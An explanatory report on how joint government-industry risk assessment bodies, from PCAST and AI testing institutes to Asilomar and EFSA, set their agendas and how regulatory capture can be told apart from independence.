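# Joint government and industry risk assessment bodies and who sets their agenda

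## The kinds of joint body and how an assessment is made

Governments often assess the risks of a new technology together with the companies that make it. Car makers help pay for research on exhaust fumes, banks exchange reports of cyberattacks with government agencies, and AI developers let government testers examine new models before public release. Governments accept this help because the people who know most about a new technology's dangers usually work for the firms that sell it. The firms also own most of the test results and accident records, and sometimes the only working copies of the product. Without the firms, a government may miss the danger altogether, but including them gives a say to people who stand to gain or lose from the result. Officials also have a stake, since a government that wants its own industry to lead the world may prefer some findings to others.

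A joint assessment body assesses risk, with both government and industry supplying members, money, data or the objects tested. Risk is distinct from hazard, though people confuse the two in everyday speech. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will, combined with how bad the harm would be. Diesel exhaust is a hazard because breathing it can cause lung cancer. The risk to a particular person depends on how much of it he or she breathes, and for how long.

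Risk assessment means finding hazards and estimating the risks they pose. For chemicals, many regulators follow a scheme that the US National Research Council set out in 1983. Assessors identify the hazard, work out how the harm grows with the dose, estimate the dose people receive, and combine these into a statement of risk.

Ranking risks takes a further judgement. The simplest method multiplies the probability of an event by its severity. An accident with a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing 10 people gives one expected death a year, as does an accident with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. The two therefore rank equally, though many people would put the larger disaster first. A new technology may have no accident record from which to calculate the probability, and the ranking then depends heavily on who estimates it.

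### Four kinds of body

An advisory committee is a group of outsiders who formally advise a government but have no power to make decisions. One American example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). President Trump created its current version in January 2025 by an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The order allows up to 24 members. Two White House officials chair the council, and the President appoints members from outside the federal government. These members are unpaid apart from travel expenses, and the Department of Energy covers the council's costs. Federal agencies must supply scientific and technical information when the co-chairs ask for it, as far as the law permits, but the order gives the council no power to demand anything from a company.

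Industry has a much larger role in an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which the firms or agencies of one sector exchange reports of threats. The US government began encouraging industries to form such centers in 1998, and financial firms set up the Financial Services ISAC the following year. Member firms elect its board and fund the center through dues. Each firm keeps the records of attacks on its own systems and decides what to share. Government agencies contribute warnings and receive information in return, which makes the center a joint body. The center can alert its members and suggest defenses but cannot order members to adopt them.

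A jointly funded research institute pays for new science, whereas a committee mostly reviews existing work. One such institute is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. In 1977, Clean Air Act requirements obliged vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions, at a time when they were on poor terms with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* calls the result "dueling, defensive science". The head of EPA and the industry's chief executives looked for a better arrangement, and the institute opened in 1980 under an independent board. EPA provides half of its core funds, according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, and the worldwide motor vehicle industry typically matches that. Researchers with grants from the institute gather and hold much of the data. The institute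 chooses studies and publishes results, but EPA keeps the power to set emission limits.

An AI testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, usually with the developer's cooperation. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described all three as technical government institutions with no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office also evaluates models, but it is a regulator. The American institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The government staffs and funds it, and developers give it access to their models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding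 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, issued in May 2026 under the institute's previous name, announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before its public release. NIST's description of the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists no power to block that release.

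### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs advisory committees. Congress passed it because committees had multiplied and outsiders could not easily see what they did. A Senate report that year warned that, without public scrutiny, committees might exert "subjective influence not in the public interest", as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) recount in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview. Agencies reported 1,021 committees under the act in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives required 3%.

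A committee under FACA cannot meet until its sponsors have filed a charter that defines its mission, its duties and how it will operate. Copies go to the head of the agency, the responsible committees of Congress, the Library of Congress and the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system. The sponsors must file again every two years. Meetings are open to the public by default, and an agency head who wants to close one must give the reasons in writing. The public can also inspect the committee's records. The act calls for a fair balance of viewpoints among the members and requires a federal officer to approve each meeting's agenda. The committee gives advice, and federal officials make the final decision. GSA's *What is FACA?* lists one exception, for a committee to which another statute gives more power.

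FACA's requirements cover fewer joint bodies than one might expect. The act applies when the President or an agency establishes a committee, or actually manages or controls it, and at least one member comes from outside the federal workforce. It therefore excludes a center that banks own and run, a research institute under an independent board, and a testing institute whose staff are all federal employees. It also excludes groups that meet only to exchange facts or to collect each participant's individual advice, so an agency can lawfully consult companies this way without a charter or public meetings. Subcommittees are also exempt if they report to a parent committee and not directly to the government. Congress can exempt other bodies by statute. Stuessy and Marchsteiner cite one that it exempted, a partnership of health insurers, law enforcement and other agencies against health-care fraud,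 which is a joint body in the full sense.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, consults outside advisers through expert groups, under rules it adopted for itself in 2016. Those rules share some of FACA's purposes. The Commission generally recruits individuals and organisations through public calls for applications, and it posts members' names, agendas and minutes in an online register. But the public has no general right to attend meetings, although a group can open its deliberations if its members vote to do so and the responsible Commission department agrees. The rules also have a weaker legal footing than FACA, because the Commission can rewrite them itself, whereas only Congress can change FACA. Neither system requires officials to follow the advice they receive.

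### From commission to report

An assessment that began in October 2026 shows roughly how the work proceeds. On October 15 a White House task force on AI adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from PCAST. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, so its own deadline falls in mid-February 2027.

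Whoever commissions an assessment decides whether it happens. PCAST must respond to requests from the President or its co-chairs, but its general duty to advise on science and technology also lets it take up subjects nobody has asked about, as far as money and time allow. A president can also abolish the committee. The January 2025 order gave PCAST two years unless the President extended its life, and an order of September 2025 continued it (Federal Register, 2025). Presidential orders in 1993 and 2019 each directed agencies to end a third of the committees they had set up at their own discretion.

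The next step is to set the remit, the written statement of the questions a body is asked to answer. For the PCAST report, the task force named three areas of AI risk: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses; and the control and accountability of models. The sponsor has the most influence over the remit, though companies and other agencies can lobby over a draft. The wording matters a good deal because "model control" might mean an AI system that acts against its developer's instructions, or little more than who may have access to the system. Job losses from AI don't fit easily into any of the three areas, so members who wanted to examine them would have to interpret the remit broadly or ask for a wider one.

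Someone must then choose the members. For a standing council such as PCAST, this happens before the question arises, and the same members may answer questions on quite different subjects. Trump announced the first 13 members in March 2026. Almost all were current or former chief executives of major technology companies, as Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The co-chairs at the time were David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office (Scientific American, 2026). The order also lets the council, in consultation with the co-chairs, set up subcommittees and technical groups, so non-members can do some of the work. At an ISAC, the firms make the equivalent choice when they elect a board.

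Companies have the most control when evidence is being gathered. PCAST cannot compel AI developers to provide evidence, but the order tells it to seek information from the private sector, universities, national laboratories, state and local governments, and nonprofit organisations. The task force has said that it will itself engage with the developers of the most advanced models. A company may answer fully, release only the results that favour it, or refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy. The government also withholds some evidence, because members without a security clearance cannot read classified material. The co-chairs may request clearances for them.

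The members then judge the risks and rank them. The order that created PCAST sets no method for this, and committees vary widely. Some assign numbers to likelihood and severity, and others argue until they have a text that everyone can sign. The chair and the staff who write the drafts can influence which risks get attention, since more people will read about a risk in the executive summary than in an appendix. Supervisors outside the committee can also press for changes. In a testing institute, they may be quite close to the work. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

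The last step is deciding whether to publish the report. Under FACA, the public can inspect a committee's records, but the law protects classified material and some commercial secrets. Outside FACA, whoever runs the body usually decides, subject to any confidentiality promises made to the firms that supplied data. Officials can also withhold their assessment rules. A June 2026 presidential order required a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not comment on whether it would release the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Several leading developers preparing for a briefing on the framework had not seen the details either.

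Membership, funding and access to data influence the assessment throughout these stages. Members know more about some dangers than others, and many work for an employer with an interest in the result. Funders can decide which studies are done, and a body that will need their money again next year has a reason to consider which findings they would prefer. Both influences can come from government as easily as from industry.

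Even a well-chosen and well-funded body can find out only what its access to data allows, and that access can differ from one product to the next. CAISSI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. American testers did not need Z.ai's permission to run it, because the company released it in June 2026 as an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. But the same testers need the developer's consent to examine an American company's unreleased model under a voluntary agreement.

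## What it means to set a risk agenda

A body's agenda is the set of risks it examines and the order of priority it gives them. Part of it is usually written down, in the remit and in the list of items for each meeting, and this is the formal agenda. The effective agenda is what the members actually spend time on and take seriously, which can differ a good deal from the formal one. A risk may get little attention because it is the last item before lunch, or never come up because everyone who might have proposed it assumed the chair would refuse.

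FACA requires a federal officer to approve an advisory committee's formal agenda. Under the United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the officer must also call each meeting or approve it in advance, must attend, and can adjourn it if they judge that to be in the public interest. Presidential advisory committees don't need approval for their agendas, but they still need an officer's consent to meet. This exemption covers PCAST and its coming report on AI risk, but it probably makes little difference there because White House officials chair the council.

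The government partner therefore has a veto over the topics of most formal meetings, and the companies have none. But the officer's approval covers only the items on the agenda. FACA also requires detailed minutes of members' discussions, but outsiders can't use them to learn about a risk that nobody mentioned.

### Keeping an issue from being raised

In the 1960s, political scientists argued about who held power in American cities. Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He counted people as influential if they got their own proposals adopted or blocked other people's. Different people prevailed on different issues, so he concluded that power was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method missed the power people exercise by sustaining the "values and rules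 of procedure" that keep an issue from coming up. They later called this nondecision-making.

Bachrach and Baratz discussed New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, a group of prominent residents who reviewed the mayor's redevelopment plans. The commission had neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. He also noticed that the mayor was very good at guessing what it would accept. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that a very powerful commission could have left the same record if the mayor never dared to propose anything it would dislike. The same difficulty arises with an advisory committee that has never rejected a topic its sponsor wanted or insisted on one the sponsor did not want.

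People can keep issues off an agenda without conspiring to do so. Dahl had remarked that none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for his study hinted at a secret group running the city. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people can dominate without being aware of it, because nobody has seriously challenged their position. A risk committee made up of engineers, for example, might leave out job losses because none of them thinks of unemployment as the sort of risk they are meant to assess.

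An event that didn't happen is very hard to study. Dahl held that a claim about hidden dominance still needed testing against actual decisions. Without such a test, a critic could blame any silence on hidden power and nobody could prove the critic wrong. Most missing topics are probably missing because they are unimportant or because another body already deals with them. A claim that a topic was excluded can be tested when the exclusion left some trace, such as an earlier draft of a remit with the topic crossed out, or a written request that a meeting didn't take up.

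### How a problem reaches officials

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon asked how some problems get officials' attention when so many compete for it. His answer, as summarised by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, involves three "streams" that run largely independently of one another. The first is problems, the second is proposals that experts and officials have been working on, often for years, and the third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. An issue reaches the agenda when somebody connects the three during a brief "policy window", which a disaster or a change of government might open. Kingdon called the people who invest time and money in making that connection policy entrepreneurs.

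DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 English-language journal articles that applied this framework between 2014 and 2022. They also report a common criticism that its users share a vocabulary but don't agree on the definitions. The framework is probably more useful as a list of places to look than for predicting which risk will come up next.

A disaster does not guarantee that a risk will get attention. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews work by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a crisis depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Chronic harms, such as a slow rise in lung disease, are at a disadvantage because they may lack the specific date and culprit that an explosion usually has.

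Signé also describes the "policy monopoly", a concept from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In a policy monopoly, one group controls both how others understand an issue and who gets into the institutions that deal with it. The agenda may then hardly change for decades. Outsiders sometimes break the monopoly by moving the issue to a different forum, for instance from a national agency to a city council.

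Companies can influence the agenda well before a joint body meets. Some researchers use the term "problem broker" for a person who persuades officials that something is a public problem, without necessarily offering a solution. Khanal and colleagues argued in 2025 that large technology companies do this for AI by drawing officials towards some issues and away from others, and that they also promote their own products as solutions and pay for lobbying and research. Public opinion may only partly offset this influence. Signé cites a 2024 study in which Schiff compared social media discussion of AI with the attention Congress gave it. Schiff found that public attention to AI's economic effects influenced Congress, but public attention to its ethics did not.

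### Four invented risks

The choice of rules can matter a great deal. Suppose a committee must rank four risks from a new technology by how many people it expects each to harm in a year.

| Risk | Yearly probability | People harmed if it happens | Expected number harmed per year | Chance of at least one case in the past ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a very large attack | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1% |
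| B: chronic illness from ordinary use | 1 | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| C: a major accident | 0.02 | 20,000 | 400 | about 18% |
| D: a smaller accident | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | about 65% |

The last column assumes that the probability was the same every year and that one year's events did not affect the next. For C, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.98, so the chance of ten such years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one accident.

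With no restrictions, the committee ranks the risks A, B, C, D. If the sponsor limits the remit to "accidents and attacks", B drops out because it is neither, and the ranking becomes A, C, D. The limit removes the second-largest risk without anyone having to dispute that it harms 600 people a year.

Suppose instead that the remit stays open, but the committee considers only harms observed in the past ten years. This almost certainly removes A and probably removes C, so the most likely ranking is B first and D second. Applying both restrictions most likely leaves only D, which came last on the full list. There is about a 28% chance that none of A, C and D occurred in the past decade, which would leave the committee with nothing to rank.

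The ten-year rule has a reasonable defence. If nobody has seen an attack like A, the figure of 0.001 must come from a model or from someone's judgement. If the true probability is ten times lower, A's expected harm falls from 1,000 to 100, level with D. But the rule is a crude remedy for this uncertainty, because it has the same effect as setting the probability to zero. It also tends to remove rare disasters in particular, which are the least likely harms to appear in a short record. A committee worried about weak estimates could keep A on the list and give a range of estimates.

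Suppose D's probability of 0.1 comes from public records of an older version of the product, while the manufacturer's unpublished tests of next year's version indicate a probability of 0.9. D's expected harm would then be 900, moving it from fourth place to second. If disclosure is voluntary, the manufacturer decides whether to show the committee those tests.

Only this last change required new evidence. The sponsor removed B by choosing a phrase, and the committee removed A and C by adopting a rule about what counts, without changing any number in the table. An outsider who reads the remit can notice that chronic illness is missing and complain, but cannot tell from a ranking that the manufacturer has better data on D.

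### Asilomar and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Genetic engineering is a real case of a deliberately narrow agenda. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA and join pieces from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, two researchers heard about these experiments and asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, though only half a day remained. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the participants discussed the subject for about half an hour the next morning and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. A few scientists had acted as problem brokers before any accident occurred, and the subject got onto the agenda because the chairs agreed to make time for it.

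In a letter published in July 1974, the Academy's committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017) reproduces the letter. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider creating an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the biological and ecological hazards, find ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for laboratories. Scientists in the field thus proposed a remit for the body that would oversee their own work, and that remit was almost entirely about containment.

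The letter also called for an international meeting, which was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists 155 participants, including 21 from the press. The organisers had invited people who worked with recombinant DNA or were considering it, along with experts on the hazards. A few came from companies, including General Electric and the drug maker G.D. Searle, and a scientist from the Roche Institute chaired the panel on animal viruses. Government and industry took part, but academic biologists dominated the meeting and had the most research at stake.

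The formal and effective agendas differed measurably. Berg and colleagues listed ethical and legal concerns as one of the meeting's five subject areas. But the program, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), included one talk on public policy after lunch on the first day and one evening of talks by lawyers on the third. The evening was to "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". Almost everything else was biology and containment. Baltimore, one of the organisers, later wrote that the alteration of human genes and biological warfare "were left for the future".

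At least one group, the activist organization Science for the People, asked for a broader discussion. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the group, whose signatories included molecular biologists. They argued that the public had to take part in decisions about the research, and that the moratorium should continue until it had ways to do so. Fredrickson records that the conference held no formal discussion of the letter. Such a record can reveal a nondecision, but it is weak evidence of suppression, because everybody had a copy of the letter and the lawyers told the scientists that same evening that the public would insist on a say.

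The government quickly took up the narrow agenda. On February 28, the day after the conference ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued fuller rules in June 1976. They included many of the Asilomar principles, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

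The committee began as a panel made up largely of scientists, and in its first years it mainly worked on which experiments needed which precautions. In late 1978, when the government substantially relaxed the rules, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee and added more people from fields such as law, ethics and environmental protection. By February 1990 one of the main items on its agenda was a proposal to extend an experiment in which doctors put a recombinant gene into cancer patients, as a marker for tracking new treatments. The alteration of human genes was one of the subjects set aside at Asilomar fifteen years earlier. The wider membership may have helped bring it to the committee, but technical progress explains this at least as well, since nobody was ready to run such an experiment in 1975.

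Biological weapons reached the agenda differently. According to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed intensified existing fears that terrorists would seek such weapons. The report called for a new oversight system for research with both peaceful and harmful uses. By the summer of 2005, a separate body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, was meeting. Minutes from NSABB (2005) record the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, telling members that existing laws on dangerous pathogens were insufficient. This sequence fits Kingdon's account fairly well because the fears already existed and a crisis gave officials a reason to act on them.

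Many of the original leaders of the 1975 Asilomar meeting returned for a reunion in 2000. Their consensus, as the convener later described it in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), was that the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had kept it to questions of safety. There is a good practical case for this view. Experiments could show whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but not whether anyone ought to alter human beings, and about 130 scientists, lawyers and officials were unlikely to settle that question in three and a half days. They did agree on how research could resume, which was the purpose of the meeting.

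Critics judge the Asilomar meeting by its effect on public trust. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-governance by scientists protected their autonomy for a while but eventually bred distrust. Events after the meeting give his argument some support. Members of Congress drafted bills, opponents sued for bans, and in June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated prohibiting all recombinant DNA research in the city, including at Harvard and MIT. Fredrickson, who was not a neutral observer because he had issued that month's research rules as NIH director, described half a decade of recriminations.

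Yet the outcome in Cambridge also suggests that the scientists' answer on safety was sound, because residents endorsed much the same precautions once they had a say. The council appointed a study commission, which spent six months on the question and then recommended that the city adopt the NIH rules as law, and the council did so.

Baltimore doubts that the method would suit current disputes about embryos and gene editing. He regards these as religious, ethical and moral questions that scientists should not answer alone, and thinks the public should be more involved. After Chinese researchers tried to change inheritable DNA in human embryos, the convener of the 2000 reunion wrote that the line between basic research and medical use had almost disappeared, which makes it much harder to hold a meeting about laboratory safety and leave other questions for later.

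## How to tell capture from independence

A useful test for capture has to be based on more than who took part. Scientists largely wrote the first rules for their own research on recombinant DNA, which some people would call capture, but a citizens' commission in Cambridge, Massachusetts, later backed much the same rules.

A group has captured a public body when it has lastingly diverted the body's work from the public interest to its own. A body is independent when it can choose its questions, obtain its evidence and publish its findings without the consent of those the findings affect. A body can lack independence without being captured. The American AI testing institute, for example, is less independent because it needs developers' consent to examine their unreleased models, but that does not show that any developer has distorted a result.

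### Regulation that industry acquires

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it. For much of the twentieth century, most economists had thought that governments regulated industries to correct market failures. The state can legally force people to do things, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually rather have limits on competitors than a subsidy, because it would have to share the subsidy with every new firm the money attracted.

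The public rarely stops capture because each consumer loses too little to bother learning about it, while a few producers with a lot at stake can organise. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, makes this argument in the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022).

Stigler tested his idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks and in states with long average rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railroads less. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

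Regulators may act on a joint assessment body's ranking of risks, so companies have reasons to care about it even though the body itself usually can't ban a truck or license a firm. A company might want its own product's risks ranked low and a rival's ranked high. Large firms might even welcome a high ranking for their own products if it led to expensive tests that small competitors could not afford.

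Stigler went further in 1975, when he wrote that researchers should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, calls this a logical mistake in the same collection of essays. Suppose a drug regulator has decades of records on old firms and almost none on new ones. A cautious official will be less certain about the new firms' products and may treat the old firms more favourably as a result, even if no firm has tried to influence anyone.

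Stigler's theory also does not easily explain why industries fight so many new rules. Carpenter notes that established drug companies strongly opposed the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, although those laws made it harder for competitors to enter the market. Peltzman accepts that industries often resist new regulation, but thinks they usually gain a prominent role in running it afterwards. If he is right, a joint body set up against an industry's wishes may still need watching ten years later.

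### A higher standard of proof

Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Regulation is captured only if it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, neither a single bad decision nor one that happens to please a company is enough to show capture.

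*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars have often accepted weak evidence of capture. For example, researchers have repeatedly quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and no evidence that it came true.

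The hardest part of their definition is the public interest, because people disagree about what it is. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggested looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works best for a regulator with a detailed law to carry out. An advisory committee may have only a short remit, which the companies may have helped to write. If they persuaded the sponsor to limit it to "accidents and attacks", the committee could follow it faithfully and still neglect chronic illness. A researcher should therefore check the remit against the body's wider legal purpose and find out who proposed the wording.

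The standard matters partly because people use accusations of capture to argue against regulating at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites the risk that large technology companies will capture new rules as one reason to rely on existing general law for AI. Carpenter and Moss think critics too often want to abandon an agency before considering how to protect it. Both positions need evidence about how common capture is. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter stress that capture varies in degree and kind between agencies.

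### Influence through information and social ties

A company can influence a body without offering its members anything. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage from the volume and complexity of the technical material they submit. Officials must consider it all, while a small charity may be unable to afford the experts needed to read it. Eventually only the companies may be able to follow the discussion. In this report, information capture also includes withholding evidence, which can have a similar result.

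*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter by the law professor James Kwak, examines how financial regulators can be influenced without payments or paperwork. According to ProMarket, Kwak identified three ways regulators come to favour an industry's positions: they see its people as members of their own group, regard them as having higher status, or have social relationships with them. Regulators influenced this way can sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

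That sincerity makes Kwak's theory difficult to test. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post, he admitted that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who has always favoured light regulation will often agree with industry, even without social ties to it. Evidence that officials changed their views after working closely with companies would help distinguish the two, especially if similar officials without those contacts did not change theirs.

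The four accounts differ most over intent. Carpenter and Moss require deliberate action by the industry, whereas Kwak includes influence that companies may have simply because they are rich and admired. The definition used here follows Carpenter and Moss, but counts invitations, friendships and flattery as action if a company uses them to win influence. Without such action, shared assumptions are better described as a bias. This bias can do just as much damage, but banning gifts or meetings will not remove it.

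### Four things that resemble capture

Capture is easiest to confuse with agreement between the body and industry. Companies and the public both want aircraft not to crash, so an aviation committee can agree with manufacturers for years without neglecting the public. Expertise can also look like capture, because the engineers who understand a product often learned about it while working for its manufacturer. Their experience may give them a conflict of interest, a financial or professional stake that could bias their judgement, but it doesn't show that the stake influenced their decisions.

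Ordinary lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and many attempts fail or improve a decision. It contributes to capture only if it lastingly diverts the body's work. Under political control, by contrast, the officials who appoint, fund or supervise a body direct its findings or agenda. If a minister orders a committee to delete a risk, the companies that benefit have not captured the committee unless they helped bring about the order.

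### Two committees with the same ranking

Suppose the government asks two committees, one of company staff and one of outsiders, to rank risks A to D from the earlier example. Both publish the correct ranking: A, B, C, D. Has the industry captured the committee of company staff?

Carpenter and Moss would not find capture on this evidence, since a correct ranking does not depart from the public interest. Stigler would ask who gains. But the two committees' rankings are identical, so they have the same effects if regulators treat them alike. Inferring capture from effects alone would then give the same verdict on both committees, so it cannot tell them apart.

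Under Wagner's theory, the outsiders could be the more vulnerable committee if they relied entirely on tests that the companies selected. Kwak's theory also gives a reason to look closely at the outsiders, because they may come to identify with the industry, while company staff already belong to it. One correct answer is not enough to show capture under either theory.

The company committee may still be unreliable. If new evidence next year shows that Risk B, chronic illness from ordinary use, is the largest risk and very expensive for the companies to fix, the committee might get the ranking wrong, even though it was right when the truth was harmless to its employers. Outsiders can judge the committee better if its record includes findings that hurt the companies.

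A correct ranking is stronger evidence of independence when it costs the companies a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Assume that half of such committees are captured. A captured committee publishes the correct ranking 60% of the time when that ranking costs the companies nothing, and 10% of the time when it costs them a lot. An uncaptured committee publishes it 90% of the time in either case. After one correct ranking that costs the companies nothing, the probability of capture falls from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. After one that costs them a lot, it falls from 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. Five correct rankings that cost the companies nothing would reduce it from 50% to only about 12%, even if each were a separate test.

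In practice, the correct ranking may be unknown, so the calculation can't settle a real case. It does suggest giving extra weight to findings that do real harm to the interests of the party suspected of capturing the body. A company loses little, for example, by letting a committee criticise a product it has already stopped selling.

### A checklist of evidence

The table lists what to look for in a real body, based on the accounts and their weaknesses. No row is enough by itself, and a charge of capture requires at least that the body departed from its public purpose and that the group that benefits took some action.

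| What to examine | Evidence for capture | Evidence against capture |
|---|---|---|
| Public purpose, in a statute or charter | The body repeatedly departs from it | The body follows it even at a cost to the group |
| Direction of errors | Mistakes mostly favour one group | Mistakes favour different groups |
| The group's actions | Letters, payments or drafts precede a change that the group wanted | Members held the same view before any contact |
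| Access to evidence | The group withheld results or sent more than others could check | Outsiders obtained and checked the same data |
| Other explanations | Ideology, inertia or official orders do not fit the timing | One of them explains the decision equally well |
| Comparison | A differently composed body reaches another answer from the same evidence | It reaches the same answer |

The comparison in the last row is rarely available, though researchers have compared the votes of drug-committee members who have company ties with the votes of those who don't. The second body also needs to be separate from the first, because their agreement is weak evidence of independence if both draw on the same twenty specialists.

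### The European chemicals threshold

A dispute at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) shows how hard it can be to establish that an agency has departed from its public purpose. EFSA advises the EU on food risks, using outside scientists and, for many products, studies that manufacturers supply. In 2011 one of its working groups was preparing an opinion on the "threshold of toxicological concern", a rule for deciding which chemicals need no further testing.

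An assessor using the method first sorts a chemical by its structure. For the class with the greatest expected toxicity, researchers collected animal studies of other chemicals and noted the highest dose of each that caused no observed effect. Only 5% of those doses were below 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing that figure by 100 for safety gives 1.5 micrograms per kilogram, or 90 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms. If people consume less than this, the assessor can usually stop. The threshold is lower for chemicals that might damage DNA, at 0.15 micrograms a day, and the method excludes some kinds of chemical altogether.

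The threshold therefore helps set the agenda, because a chemical below it may get no further attention. Manufacturers can save money on tests, and laboratories use fewer animals. Officials can also use the method to judge an untested contaminant. The main danger is that an unusual chemical may be harmful at a dose that was safe for the chemicals in the original studies.

The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe criticised the working group's membership in a December 2011 report, *A Toxic Mixture?* It counted ten of the thirteen members as having industry links or a record of developing or promoting the method. Many of the connections were through the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food and chemical companies fund. An expert group at ILSI's European branch had published an influential version of the method in 2004. EFSA defended how it screened experts' declared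 interests and said that an interest was not necessarily a conflict.

EFSA's Scientific Committee adopted the opinion in 2012, supporting the method for screening but not as a substitute for the toxicity data that EU law requires for products such as pesticides. EFSA and the World Health Organization reviewed the method with outside experts in 2014 and again supported it, with some changes. EFSA issued detailed guidance in 2019.

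EFSA changed its conflict-of-interest rules more than it changed the method. It adopted a new independence policy in December 2011 and more detailed rules the following year. In May 2012 the chair of its management board left after accepting a post at ILSI's European branch, and the European Parliament postponed approval of EFSA's 2010 accounts amid concern about conflicts of interest. In 2017 EFSA adopted another policy, which introduced a two-year cooling-off period for experts with certain industry ties.

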